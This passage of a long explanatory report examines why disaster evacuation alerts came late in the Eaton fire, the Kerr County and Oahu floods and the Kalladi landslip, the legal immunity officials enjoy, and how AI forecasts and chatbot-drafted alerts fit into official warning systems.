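The Office of Emergency Management's representative at the command post passed the list of zones to colleagues at the county's emergency operations centre. They wrote the message and sent it through Genasys, software that divides the county into evacuation zones and sends alerts to phones in each. Residents received it at about 3:30 a.m., nine hours after the fire began.

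McChrystal Group, consultants hired by the county's supervisors, found the written rules on who could order an evacuation unclear and contradictory in its *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025). In practice the emergency managers, whose office could reach every phone in Altadena, waited for the fire commanders, who could not see the fire. The managers received no instruction to send anything for the Eaton fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., according to the extracts from the review that Los Angeles County published.

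The same chain had worked quickly east of Lake Avenue. An advisory went out about half an hour after ignition, and the first orders followed at 7:26 p.m. By 9:00 p.m. the orders extended to Lake Avenue, a boundary planners had used when they drew the zones. Commanders considered the evacuated area a large buffer because homes were burning farther east and a 1993 fire had also spread east.

The west side at first received neither an order nor a warning. In January 2025 the county had no policy of warning the zones next to an evacuated zone, although commanders sometimes did so. Such a policy would have been a form of pre-authorisation, and the 9:00 p.m. orders would have triggered a warning across Lake Avenue almost six and a half hours before the first alert there.

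### What the commanders knew before 2:18 a.m.

Sheriff's deputies were going door to door in west Altadena more than three hours before the alert. Around the same time, a squad of county paramedics there reported burning embers falling "like snow" and buildings on fire. Both details come from an investigation that the state governor commissioned from the Fire Safety Research Institute, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026). The paramedics were working outside the command structure for the fire, so their report never reached the fire's commanders.

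The investigators added that commanders could have acted sooner if 911 calls had gone to the operations chief, who directed the crews in the field. But Citygate wrote that dispatchers began forwarding 911 information to that chief at about 10:15 p.m. Both statements can be true if dispatchers forwarded only some of the calls, or if the important ones got lost among the rest. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., the chief received a new request about a burning building every two minutes on average.

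The main factual dispute is whether anyone recommended the evacuation earlier. Fire department staff told McChrystal Group that a little before midnight they had suggested evacuating the foothills from Altadena west to La Cañada. Commanders did not recall this. Citygate examined the operations chief's phone and found a six-minute call to the incident commander at 11:24 p.m., followed by texts that named two zones in Sierra Madre, on the fire's eastern side, and ended "All along the foothill". Citygate concluded that the chief and the commander had been discussing only Sierra Madre.

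The texts support that reading, but people can discuss more in six minutes than they put in a text afterwards. The same two people also spoke at 11:54 p.m., which fits "a little before midnight" better. Citygate found no report that they discussed evacuation zones in that call, but that finding relies on the participants' memories. The texts also show that the chief was asking for something the county had already done. It had ordered both Sierra Madre zones to evacuate 22 minutes earlier, at 11:08 p.m.

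If the suggestion reached a commander just before midnight, the decision took about three and a half hours. Otherwise, counting from the radio report at 2:18 a.m., the order took 67 minutes, with about 42 spent choosing the zones and 25 sending the message.

Fire-spread software played no part that night. Citygate explained that specialists can predict a fire's path from weather, vegetation and slope, but the models don't work among buildings. They also need regular observations of the real fire, which nobody could supply without aircraft. The lack of observations is the stronger reason, because the fire crossed miles of wild mountainside before it reached the houses.

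A simpler tool might have helped more. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, maps a fire's hottest edge from satellite images every 15 to 45 minutes. Its maps show the fire moving a long way west across the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. The commanders did not have these maps that night, but Citygate later used them to reconstruct the fire. The maps also support the county's defence, because they show the main front crossing Lake Avenue at about 5:13 a.m., nearly two hours after the order. But smaller fires had arrived much earlier, and a house west of Lake Avenue was burning by 12:55 a.m.

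### "No failure"

Citygate's first finding was that incident command had not failed and could not reasonably have asked for the evacuation sooner. Residents reacted angrily. The group Altadena for Accountability called the report "deflection without accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026). Kathryn Barger, a county supervisor, accepted that commanders had not delayed deliberately but had earlier spoken of a "breakdown" in the alerts.

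The two investigations disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Citygate asked whether commanders had acted reasonably on what they knew. The Fire Safety Research Institute also asked why they knew so little, and found that the fire department had never set up a formal evacuation branch within its command. The judge in Valencia blamed Pradas and Argüeso for failing to send firefighters to look at the ravines. By that standard, a commander who loses his aircraft at 6:45 p.m. would have to find another way to see the western side.

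Citygate's independence is also open to question. The fire department initiated the review of its own decisions, and the county hired the firm through its lawyers, who claimed legal privilege over the work. By August 2026 the department had given a different account. In Los Angeles County's *Joint Feasibility and Status Report on Implementation of After-Action Report (AAR) Recommendations* (2026), the department, the sheriff and the emergency managers wrote that the fires had exposed "critical gaps" in notifications and evacuations.

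### The State Auditor's findings

California's State Auditor, Grant Parks, published a review on 1 December 2026 which found that nine groups of zones in the Eaton fire received orders on their phones only when the fire was within half a mile or already inside. One zone in the middle of Altadena never received the alert. The Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* quotes the review's finding that, in one case, county firefighters took more than 40 minutes to confirm where the fire was, and the alert went out more than an hour after they first learned of a possible threat. Those durations are close to the 42 and 67 minutes above and may describe the same episode, but the quoted passage gives no clock times.

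Under the earlier model's invented figures, a 40-minute check is never the best option when there is an hour to act, because either acting at once or ignoring the threat does better. For real commanders, confirming the location also showed which streets to empty. They also had more choices, as they could have sent a warning while they checked and then upgraded it to an order.

MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reported that all 19 deaths occurred in the nine groups of zones with late alerts, but that the auditors did not establish that the delay caused any of them. The overlap is weaker evidence of a causal link than it appears, because those were also the places the fire reached.

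The same audit found late or missing alerts in the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people on the other side of Los Angeles. Three zones never received an evacuation order by phone, and five received one late. In Mandeville Canyon the alert came about 27 minutes after the fire, according to Canyon News' *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late* (2026). The city replied that one of its alerts was for the zone where the fire began, so that alert could not have come before the fire.

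County officials said they welcomed all such reviews but had not yet read the final report because of a flood. They admitted missing the Altadena zone and blamed a system issue, but said the zone was on a public list of evacuated zones, which residents could have found on social media or in Watch Duty, a wildfire app. The list could help only people who were already looking for evacuation information. Officials had also not interrupted television and radio broadcasts, although state guidelines recommend doing so, because those alerts cannot target one area and might cause panic. Canyon News reported that the county disagreed with several findings.

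According to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*, the auditors want the state's emergency office to confirm through a second source that local agencies have sent their alerts, and the agencies have until June 2027 to carry out the recommendations. This check would happen after the decision to send an alert, so it would catch a missed zone without delaying alerts to the others.

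In the same month, a software failure sent evacuation warnings for another fire, in Woodland Hills, to phones across Southern California instead of only the smaller area they were meant for. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure* reported that members of Congress then called for an investigation. Officials deciding whether to send an alert therefore had recent evidence that a false one could also bring scrutiny.

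### Kerr County: a request for a supervisor

In the early hours of 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River in Kerr County rose 26 feet in 45 minutes. The flood killed more than 100 people in the county, including at least 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. The sociologist and columnist Tufekci (2025), in *Link between flood warnings and people wasn’t there*, compared the weather service's warnings with the messages from local officials:

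- 1:14 a.m.: first of three increasingly serious weather service warnings
- 4:03 a.m.: second warning
- 5:16 a.m.: Kerrville police post a warning on Facebook
- 5:32 a.m.: the county sheriff's office posts one too
- 6:06 a.m.: third weather service warning
- 6:22 a.m.: Kerrville city hall posts about "much needed rain"
- 7:32 a.m.: the city tells people by the river to move to higher ground immediately

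Four hours passed between the first federal warning and the first local one. During that gap, at 4:22 a.m., a volunteer firefighter radioed the sheriff's dispatcher to report water over a highway sign. He asked for a CodeRED, the county's phone alert, telling people in Hunt, a community upstream, to find higher ground. The dispatcher told him to stand by because a supervisor had to approve it. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, obtained a recording of the exchange and reported that the alert came more than an hour later, and that some residents did not receive one until mid-morning.

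The firefighter could see the water, but the dispatcher, who could contact the alert system, had no authority to use it. At a hearing in Kerrville on 31 July 2025, state legislators heard where the people with that authority had been. The county's emergency management coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep. The county judge, who heads the county government in Texas, had been away at a lake house. The sheriff said he was woken at about 4:20 a.m.

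Tufekci blames the gap partly on federal cuts. The weather service's local warning coordinator, whose job was to make sure officials acted on forecasts, had taken early retirement and nobody replaced him. She concedes that he might not have changed the outcome, and she wrote her opinion column ten days after the flood, before any inquiry. The local history is firmer evidence. For years Kerr County officials discussed a warning system of radar, gauges and sirens that would cost about $1 million. They applied to several state agencies for the money and gave up when the agencies refused.

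The county therefore had no flood-prediction software of its own, and CodeRED only delivers messages. A prediction would still have needed the supervisor's approval, but it might have gained time if it had woken one of the three officials at 1:14 a.m. A little more time could have saved lives at Camp Mystic, since the girls in cabins on slightly higher ground, less than a quarter of a mile away, survived.

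### Oahu: a gauge without an alarm

The flood on Oahu's North Shore began on the evening of 19 March 2026. The forecasts were poor. Weather service forecasters had expected about a quarter of an inch of rain that afternoon, and Honolulu's mayor was told to expect two or three inches overnight. A radar on the neighbouring island of Molokai, which would have helped forecasters locate the rain, had been out of service since 12 March. Forecasters called the uncertainty "atypically high".

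The best evidence came from a gauge on Kaukonahua Stream near Otake Camp, a small settlement upstream of the town of Waialua. The Honolulu news site Civil Beat compared the gauge's readings with what officials did.

| Time | Stream gauge | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:25 p.m. | Up 2 feet in two hours | City emergency staff off duty |
| 8:52 p.m. | Rising | Flood advisory to the 11 percent of residents who subscribe to city texts |
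| 10:00 p.m. | Rising | City opens its emergency operations centre |
| 10:57 p.m. | About 24 feet | Weather service warning reaches phones across the north of the island |
| 11:40 p.m. | 28 feet, where flooding starts | Weather service has just warned of a "life-threatening situation" |
| 11:50 p.m. | 29.3 feet | No evacuation order |
| Midnight | Over 30 feet | Officials concentrate on reservoirs and dams |
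| 3:40 a.m. | | City advises people to leave only if they can do so safely |
| About 5:30 a.m. | | City orders evacuation of Waialua and Haleiwa |

Randal Collins, who directs the city's emergency management department, told the council that his staff had not known about the rise at 8:25 p.m. Stream monitors do not alert anyone when the water goes above normal, and no 911 operator called his staff, according to a Civil Beat report carried by WTOP. The department has 15 full-time positions, and Collins wants eight more, partly so that someone can watch the gauges.

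An automatic alarm would be cheaper than eight people and would have rung nine hours before the order. But it would have solved only half the problem, because after 10:00 p.m. people who had the reading did too little. The operations centre was fully staffed by then and, by Collins's account, following the stream. On 13 March the city had evacuated Otake Camp when the water reached 29 feet. Six days later the water passed 29 feet at about 11:50 p.m., and the order came five hours and 40 minutes after that.

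Council member Val Okimoto asked why the city had waited when it had acted at a lower level the week before. Collins answered that an evacuation depends on more than one gauge, that Otake Camp often floods, and that his staff were watching a 120-year-old dam whose failure could have killed thousands. By the time they understood the flood, he thought it dangerous to have people drive in the dark. That danger was as good a reason to order an evacuation at 11:50 p.m., when more roads were open, as it was to not order one at 3:40 a.m.

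Mike Formby, the city's managing director, added that officials must expect Dole, which owns the dam, and others to call an evacuation premature. If a rule had required evacuating the camp whenever the gauge reached 29 feet, the city could have cited it if Dole objected. To judge whether such a rule is worth having, the city would need to know how often the stream reaches that level without flooding the towns below. Some false alarms would be acceptable for one small camp but less so for two towns.

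### Why a late warning seldom leads to damages

*Official immunity* refers to the legal rules that protect public bodies or officials from damages claims over discretionary or emergency decisions. In the United States, federal and state rules differ but share the same main ideas.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, except over a "discretionary function". The Supreme Court set out the test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific action or left the employee a choice. If the employee had a choice, the government is immune only if it was the kind of choice that involves weighing public policy, such as how to spend a limited budget.

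In *Brown v. United States* (1986), fishermen had died in a storm that the weather service failed to predict, and a trial judge blamed a broken weather buoy that the government had not repaired. The appeal court reversed the award to the families because the government's choices about its buoys were discretionary. Anyone who sued over the Molokai radar would have to explain why the radar was different from the buoy.

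California also protects discretionary acts, but its courts have interpreted the protection narrowly. In *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), officials placed a violent teenager with a foster mother without warning her, and he attacked her. The state Supreme Court held that immunity covers basic policy decisions but not a failure to warn while carrying one out. The ruling may not help families in Altadena, because the state's Emergency Services Act separately protects public bodies that fail to perform a discretionary function in an emergency, and another statute bars claims for injuries caused in fighting fires. The families would probably have to show that some law left the commanders no choice about the alert.

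In Texas, by contrast, counties are immune unless the Texas Tort Claims Act makes an exception, mainly for vehicles and for the condition or use of property. The state's Supreme Court has held that information is not tangible property, so a claim that a dispatcher failed to send a message hardly fits the property exception. The Act also protects counties from claims over most emergency responses unless the employee was reckless.

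Even where officials have no immunity, a claimant must show that they owed a duty. Under the public duty doctrine, which many states follow, an individual cannot sue over a breach of a duty owed to the public as a whole. Courts make an exception where officials have dealt with the victim directly. New York's highest court requires that the officials took on a duty to act for the victim, knew that inaction could cause harm, and had direct contact with the victim, and that the victim reasonably relied on their promise.

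An emergency call can meet that test. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman called 911 about a burglar, and the operator told her help was coming but recorded the wrong address. She was killed, and the court upheld damages because she had stayed in the house relying on the answer. By the same reasoning, a resident whom a dispatcher wrongly told to stay home has a better claim than one who was told nothing. The doctrine protects public budgets, and it is defensible because an agency that owed damages for every late warning might send alerts constantly, but it gives an agency the most protection when the agency tells residents nothing.

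The immunity rules can also discourage agencies from writing the kind of trigger that Mileti and Sorensen's dam guide recommends. Under the *Berkovitz* test, a federal policy worded "evacuate at 29 feet" can remove an employee's discretion and therefore the government's immunity, while one worded "consider evacuating" preserves both. In California, only a law or regulation has this effect, so a county can adopt an internal trigger at less legal risk. Lawmakers could remove the disincentive by protecting agencies that follow a published trigger, even when the evacuation proves unnecessary.

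Plaintiffs tend to sue defendants without immunity. Many Eaton fire claimants are suing Southern California Edison, the utility whose power lines they say started the fire, and families of girls who died at Camp Mystic sued its owners in November 2025. A company that sells prediction software could also be sued, because it cannot automatically rely on a county's immunity. Governments sometimes pay anyway, as they did after the 2023 fire in Lahaina on Maui, where officials did not sound the sirens. The state and county joined several companies in a settlement of about $4 billion.

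### Hearings, audits, resignations and a civil rights inquiry

The Honolulu council got answers fastest, questioning Collins in public within two weeks of the flood. He had already told Civil Beat, "I'll take ownership of the decisions we made that night." This form of accountability requires officials to explain their decisions but involves no payment or punishment. American immunity may make such openness easier, since Pradas, who faces a possible conviction in Spain, answered none of her parliament's questions. The comparison is limited, though, because Los Angeles County has similar protection and still involved its lawyers in the Citygate review.

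Audits take longer but are more thorough. John Harabedian, the state assemblyman for Altadena, ordered the California audit in June 2025, according to Pasadena Now, and the results came 18 months later. The auditors could compare agencies and read records that no resident could obtain. But audits assign faults to agencies rather than named people, and their recommendations can go years without being carried out. After the fires, legislators held a hearing on an older state audit, *California Is Not Adequately Prepared to Protect Its Most Vulnerable Residents from Natural Disasters*, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The 2026 audit again recommended better evacuation help for people with disabilities, after finding that most of the 31 victims of the two fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities.

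Few officials have lost their jobs over the timing of an alert. McGowan was still the county's contact for the reforms in August 2026, and the county fire chief, Anthony Marrone, was still in office when he published the Citygate report in May. Los Angeles's mayor dismissed the city fire chief in February 2025, but she cited staffing on the morning of the Palisades fire. The clearest resignation was that of Maui's emergency chief, who cited his health when he left in August 2023, a day after he publicly defended the decision not to sound the sirens.

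In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a civil rights investigation into the Eaton fire response. He called the delay in west Altadena indisputable and said, "We're here to ask why," according to CBS News' *Independent report finds that Eaton Fire evacuation orders were not delayed* (2026). His office is examining whether the alerts and the allocation of fire engines disadvantaged a historically Black neighbourhood. The investigation therefore has to compare the west side with the east, whereas a damages claim would have to focus on one victim and one duty.

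Citygate found no sign that race, age or income had influenced the commanders, and said planners had used Lake Avenue as a boundary because it was convenient. That answers an accusation of deliberate discrimination but leaves open whether the county's maps, crews and phone alerts served one side of the street worse than the other. To settle that, Bonta's investigators would need to examine the decisions that shaped the response, both before the fire and on the night.

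## Official weather warnings that rest on AI forecasts

A local official who has to order an evacuation usually starts from a weather service's warning. AI has changed the forecast behind that warning more than it has changed the evacuation order. In 2025 a Google model predicted the paths of Atlantic hurricanes better than the American government's main global model, and Google publishes flood forecasts for rivers in more than 80 countries. But the power to issue an official warning belongs to public bodies, and the law often permits them to issue one without requiring it.

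### One official voice

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) wants each country's national weather or water service to be the "single official and authoritative voice" for weather and flood warnings. The phrase comes from WMO's *Provisional Annotated Agenda of the Extraordinary Session of the World Meteorological Congress*, which explained the purpose of new rules on early warning services. Member countries approved the rules in October 2025. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), the rules should help to write that role into national law.

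The argument for having one body issue all warnings is that residents look for confirmation before they move, so two sources that disagree give them a reason to wait. But everyone then depends on that body having a good forecast and someone awake to act on it.

WMO cannot impose the principle on its members. Its convention asks them to do their utmost to carry out its decisions, but a country that finds a technical requirement impracticable can say so and give its reasons. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* accepts that AI is changing who produces forecasts, and states that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and turning it into action. This makes forecasters responsible for checking the output, but does not settle who is liable, or who has to explain, when the check takes too long.

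### Who may warn and who must

Under a US federal statute, the Secretary of Commerce "shall have charge" of issuing storm warnings, a job carried out by the National Weather Service. The statute does not specify how bad a forecast must be before the service issues a warning. The service can send its most serious warnings straight to mobile phones, but it cannot order evacuations, which are up to state and local officials. Spain has a similar division, in which the weather agency issues warnings and a regional government issues alerts.

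A county or city that wants to use the federal phone alert system must sign an agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, train its staff and get its state's approval for the kinds of alerts it will send. The agreement allows it to send alerts but does not require it to. Private forecasters can publish warnings without permission, but passing one off as the government's is a federal crime.

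Japan is much stricter. Its Meteorological Service Act requires the Japan Meteorological Agency to issue warnings to the public, and article 23 forbids almost everyone else to issue weather, flood or tsunami warnings. A mayor whose town has lost contact with the agency may still warn of a tsunami. Companies need a permit to publish forecasts. A separate disaster law requires mayors to pass official warnings on to residents but lets them decide whether to order an evacuation.

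| | Official weather warning | Evacuation | Private warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weather service has the duty, with no fixed trigger | State and local officials may order it | Legal unless they pose as official |
| Japan | Meteorological agency must issue it | Mayors may order it | Almost entirely forbidden |
| India | Ministries and departments that the government names | State and district authorities may act | A crime if false and causing panic |

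All three countries leave evacuation orders to official discretion. Under India's Disaster Management Act of 2005, that discretion can extend to doing nothing. According to the text on India Code, the government's online law library, a state must take the measures that national guidelines specify and any others that it considers necessary. The Act lists "adequate warning systems" only among the measures that a state "may" take. When a disaster threatens, the state's executive committee "may" direct an evacuation and inform the public. District authorities have similar powers, also introduced by "may". So unless the national guidelines demand more, the Act lets a state choose whether to have a warning system and whether to use it.

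The choice has limits, because common-law courts have long held that a body with a power meant to protect others can have a duty to use it. A district authority can also issue orders that other district-level officials are "bound to carry out". Anyone who refuses a direction under the Act without reasonable cause faces up to six months in prison, or up to a year if the refusal leads to deaths.

The law is more lenient toward officials who are slow. An officer commits an offence by ceasing or refusing to perform a duty, which hardly describes delaying a decision by asking for more meetings, and prosecuting the offence requires the government's consent. Section 74 gives officials immunity for any warning they send but does not mention warnings they withhold, although a general protection for acts done in good faith might cover some of those. On paper, an Indian official is safer sending a doubtful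 warning than withholding a sound one, the reverse of the incentive that American managers described.

### Five letters about a heap of soil

The Kerala High Court has been examining how this works in practice, in a case that involved neither AI nor a weather forecast. On 7 July 2026, water, mud and boulders came down on a road tunnel site at Kalladi in Wayanad, a hill district of Kerala in southern India, and killed eight people. The court already had a case open on disaster prevention, after landslides in the same district in 2024. It asked Renjith Thampan, its *amicus curiae* (a lawyer appointed to advise the judges), to report on the new disaster.

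The amicus curiae's report to the Kerala High Court said the disaster "was foreseen, in writing, five times over". The contractor had left nearly 100,000 cubic metres of excavated soil near the tunnel mouth instead of taking it to approved dumps, according to Onmanorama's *Kalladi landslip was predicted five times, Amicus Curiae tells Kerala HC* (2026). The district disaster authority wrote five times to the state's public works department and the agency running the project to have the soil removed. Inspectors also found the retaining wall and the tarpaulin over the heap inadequate, and said families living near a bridge should move out if heavy rain came. The New Indian Express' *Wayanad tunnel site landslip was foreseeable tragedy* adds that the contractor was reportedly told to stop work on 27 June, ten days before the slide.

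The district authority had the power to give orders but kept writing letters. Thampan blames the state's executive committee, which decided on 3 June that disaster authorities could not intervene in a project that already had environmental clearance. In his view, this disabled the only body that was actively warning about the heap. He argued that the decision was wrong in law because section 72 of the Act overrides any inconsistent law. On 24 July, the court agreed that the authority's position was wrong and said it had a clear responsibility, as ETV Bharat's *കള്ളാടി മണ്ണിടിച്ചിൽ* (2026) reported.

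That ruling corrects the state committee, but it only partly excuses the district. Any letter sent before 3 June went out before anyone had told the district that it could not act. The district's responsibility also depends on whether the letters were directions or requests. Thampan treats them as directions, and if they were, the people who ignored them may have committed an offence. If they were only requests, the district could have ordered people to remove the soil but instead recommended it, leaving the decision to people with less reason to make it.

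The cause is also in dispute. The News Minute's *In loose soil* reports that the top of the slide was in a patch of forest, and the contractor, Dilip Buildcon, says the slide began 10 to 12 feet above the land under its control. A forest officer confirmed the location but said the patch was part of the area handed over for the project. A state minister pointed to excavated soil in the debris. If the slope above failed first, the accident predicted in the letters was not the one that happened, even if the heap made it deadlier. The government gave its expert committee a month to settle the matter, but the committee had not reported after four months, according to Onmanorama's *Stalled Wayanad tunnel work could mean additional cost of ₹865 crore* (2026).

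Onmanorama's *More than 100 days after Kalladi landslip* (2026) reported that the public works minister, asked why the soil was still there, said the company had told the government that it needed the soil for construction and that removing it would be difficult. The warnings may even hurt the victims. Onmanorama's *Wayanad landslip* (2026) explains that the contractor's insurer could refuse to pay if the contractor consciously disregarded the warnings, so Thampan wants compensation to go ahead without waiting for the insurer.

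He also wants the investigation to cover every officer whose act or omission helped keep the heap in place. He recommends rain gauges and slope sensors that alert the public at set thresholds. Because these alerts would be pre-authorised, residents would not have to depend on a committee's view of its own powers, though the alerts would not have removed the heap.

Three months later, in neighbouring Tamil Nadu, forecasters did issue a warning. At 2 p.m. on 23 October the Geological Survey of India listed Burliyar among several places where isolated landslides could occur, and rated the chance in the area as moderate. That night a landslide there buried a bus and killed its driver. The state's disaster commissioner told The New Indian Express that the warning was very general and difficult to act on. The bulletin was general, covering 24 hours and several towns, but the Survey had also recorded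 14 earlier landslides on about five kilometres of the road the bus was on, enough to identify one stretch to close or watch. The warning also never appeared in the state's public alert app, though posting it there required no judgement about which road to close.

### What a hurricane forecaster adds

At the National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the US weather service, a forecaster on duty compares many computer models and writes one official forecast. The older models calculate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, which takes hours. Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which the centre's forecasters began to use in the 2025 season, was trained on decades of weather records and data on nearly 5,000 past cyclones. It takes minutes to produce 50 possible versions of a storm's next 15 days.

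Before the season, Google tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and reported that its five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storms' actual positions than those of the leading European ensemble. The first season gave a more independent test. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, calculated preliminary average errors for five-day Atlantic forecasts of about 165 nautical miles for Google's model and 360 for the US government's main global model. A season of 13 named storms is a small sample, and the American model performed worse than usual that year. But on McNoldy's figures, Google's model was also more accurate than the Hurricane Center's official forecast.

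That is awkward for anyone who thinks a human check improves the result. A forecaster's main tool is to blend models, and blending works only with the right weights. Suppose, to simplify, that the two averages are standard deviations and that the two models' errors are independent. A forecaster who gives weight *w* to the worse model and 1−*w* to the better one has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2\cdot 165^2+w^2\cdot 360^2}$$

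Weighting the two models equally (*w* = 0.5) gives an error of 198 nautical miles, which is worse than using Google's model alone. The best weight for the worse model is about 0.17, which lowers the error to 150. So even a model with twice the error can improve the forecast if it gets a small weight. In practice, though, the models start from many of the same observations, and their errors tend to be correlated. Once that correlation passes 0.46 (165 divided by 360), giving the worse model any weight increases the error.

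Forecasters can't look up these weights, because the best model may change from year to year. In June 2025 nobody knew that a model in its first season would be the most accurate. Forecasters also do work that track error doesn't measure, such as deciding which stretch of coast to put under a warning and explaining how sure they are. SAPEA's European review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), concluded that AI does well on standardised tasks with plenty of data but is not yet well suited to new situations or moral trade-offs. Predicting a storm's track is closer to a standardised task than deciding how much coast to warn, which is more like the situations and trade-offs that AI is not yet well suited to.

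In October 2025, Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty at the Hurricane Center, partly followed Google's AI model when he predicted that Tropical Storm Melissa would reach category 4 within about a day. He wrote in his published discussion that roughly 40 of the model's 50 runs had Melissa reaching category 5, but that he was not ready to forecast that intensity while the track was uncertain. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October as a category 5 hurricane.

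The model was right, but Papin's caution probably did little harm. A hurricane warning does not depend on the category, and he had reported the model's more severe forecast in the same document as the official one, where an emergency manager in Kingston could read it. If he had left out the 40 out of 50 figure, his caution would have been much harder to defend.

### River forecasts without the power to warn

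Google's advantage in river forecasting is mostly in places with few gauges. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that their model forecast extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system estimated them on the same day. That comparison does not show how the model performs against a local service with detailed knowledge of its river. The forecasts are on a public website.

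WMO and Google have tested AI river forecasting in a pilot study with the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. The study is meant to show how AI could complement the services' existing work, and the services keep the authority to issue warnings. South Korea's river service already issues risk signals from a neural network. The country is also funding a five-year WMO project, started in May 2026, in other countries.

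WMO says that AI models may do less well where observations are sparse and in rare events, which is a good reason for a local check. Those are the conditions in which a poor country most needs the models. WMO's Congress also recognised "considerable challenges" in using AI to forecast local, high-impact weather and floods. A mayor needs to know which streets will be under water, and a forecast that a river will reach a level it exceeds once in 20 years doesn't show that, so someone in the national service has to know or find out.

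A public forecast also makes official silence easier to see. Suppose Google's map shows extreme danger on a river on Monday, the national service warns on Wednesday and the town floods on Thursday. The service may have had a good reason to wait, perhaps because the model often exaggerates floods on that river. But it will have to explain why it waited, and residents can compare the two dates. The officials in Valencia could argue about which emails they had read, but anyone could have seen a forecast that was on an open website for two days.

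### Chatbots in the county office

Local emergency managers have also begun to use chatbots. In 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and had heard about the incident from a meteorologist, told the environmental news site Grist that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and that the AI "did what he wanted it to do".

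The manager had the authority to send messages but no training in checking a wind forecast. The usual roles were reversed, because the person at the approval step supplied the conclusion and the software produced a professional-looking picture of it. He could hardly have caught the mistake by reviewing the picture himself, since he already believed it, but a call to the local weather service office might have caught it.

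Most emergency agencies do not let their staff use generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed were certain that many employees use it anyway, some on personal accounts. If an employee uses it secretly, nobody will have a record of what the software suggested and what the employee changed. That makes it much harder to investigate a bad alert, which is a stronger argument for regulated use than the quality of the drafts.

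AI can draft good alerts. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, ran a real flood alert from a New Mexico county through software made by a company called EM1. The original misspelled "breached" and told people to evacuate without saying who was writing, where the flood was or who should go. In a few seconds, the software produced a version that named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through the water. EM1 trained the model on Sutton's research, so she is not a neutral judge. The claim that the model already writes better alerts than almost any human manager comes from the company's executives.

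The rewritten alert also had blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, because the software could detect that these facts were missing but could not supply them. Filling in such facts is what delayed the order in Altadena, where commanders spent about 42 minutes choosing zones, and a chatbot saves none of that time. It can save time on the writing. One of Bernfeld's managers estimated that a short message takes six minutes to write, so if a chatbot drafts it in seconds, someone can spend three minutes checking it and still send the alert sooner.

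Rob Dale, a former meteorologist who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, has drafted practice alerts with AI. He would let a chatbot write a real alert, but he wants to control sending it. Similarly, none of EM1's roughly 100 public clients uses the software to automate severe weather alerts. Dale's rule is sensible for wording, since he can judge in a minute whether a message is clear and names the right town. It protects people less if the draft contains a forecast that the sender can't judge, as the Alabama graphic did.

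### When the forecaster and the model disagree

A forecaster can be wrong by following a bad model or by overriding a good one, and the two mistakes look different afterwards.

| | The model was right | The model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster followed it | A sound warning | A false or missing warning, with the model to point to |
| Forecaster overrode it | A false or missing warning, with the ignored forecast on file | A mistake avoided, which few people notice |

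A forecaster who cares mainly about avoiding blame would do best to follow the model. Forecasters improve on the model in the bottom-right cell, where they correctly overrule it, but these cases don't make headlines. Inquiries examine only the storms that went badly, so a weather service that wants to know whether its forecasters do better than the software has to count all four cells over many storms.

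American courts have so far not made the government pay much for either mistake. The discretionary function exception, which defeated the fishermen's families in *Brown*, protects judgements about how to forecast, and deciding how far to trust a new model looks like that kind of judgement. The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims that arise from misrepresentation, which courts take to include careless misinformation as well as lies. In *National Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1954), Kansas City businesses said they had left their goods in place because federal forecasters wrongly told them the river would not flood, and they lost the case. A family would have a better chance if the weather service had a rule requiring forecasters to warn whenever the model's forecast passed a certain figure, and a forecaster broke it.

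In another case without AI, Japan's meteorological agency, which also warns of volcanic eruptions, counted 52 small earthquakes under Mount Ontake on 10 September 2014 and 85 the next day. Its own criteria for raising the alert level mentioned 50 a day, but as one factor in an overall judgement, and the agency kept the alert at its lowest level. The volcano erupted on 27 September, and 63 hikers died or went missing.

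Families sued the state. In 2022 a district court found that the agency had neglected its duty by keeping the level unchanged without sufficiently examining signs that the ground was deforming. It rejected the claims anyway, because a higher level might not have closed the summit in time. In 2024 the Tokyo High Court upheld the result and did not consider the agency's decision unlawful. The families faced the same obstacle as prosecutors in Valencia, who must show that an earlier alert would have saved each person.

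If the agency had used an AI model that rated an eruption as likely, the families' first argument would have been stronger, because ignoring a forecast looks worse than weighing a count of tremors, but their second problem would have remained. The judges would also have wanted to know how often the model had given the same rating to volcanoes that did not erupt. That question also applies to the flood model of the Poyo ravine.

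The state usually answers in place of the forecaster, often with an explanation instead of compensation. Papin's discussion of Melissa is useful as an explanation because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

### Forecasters outside government

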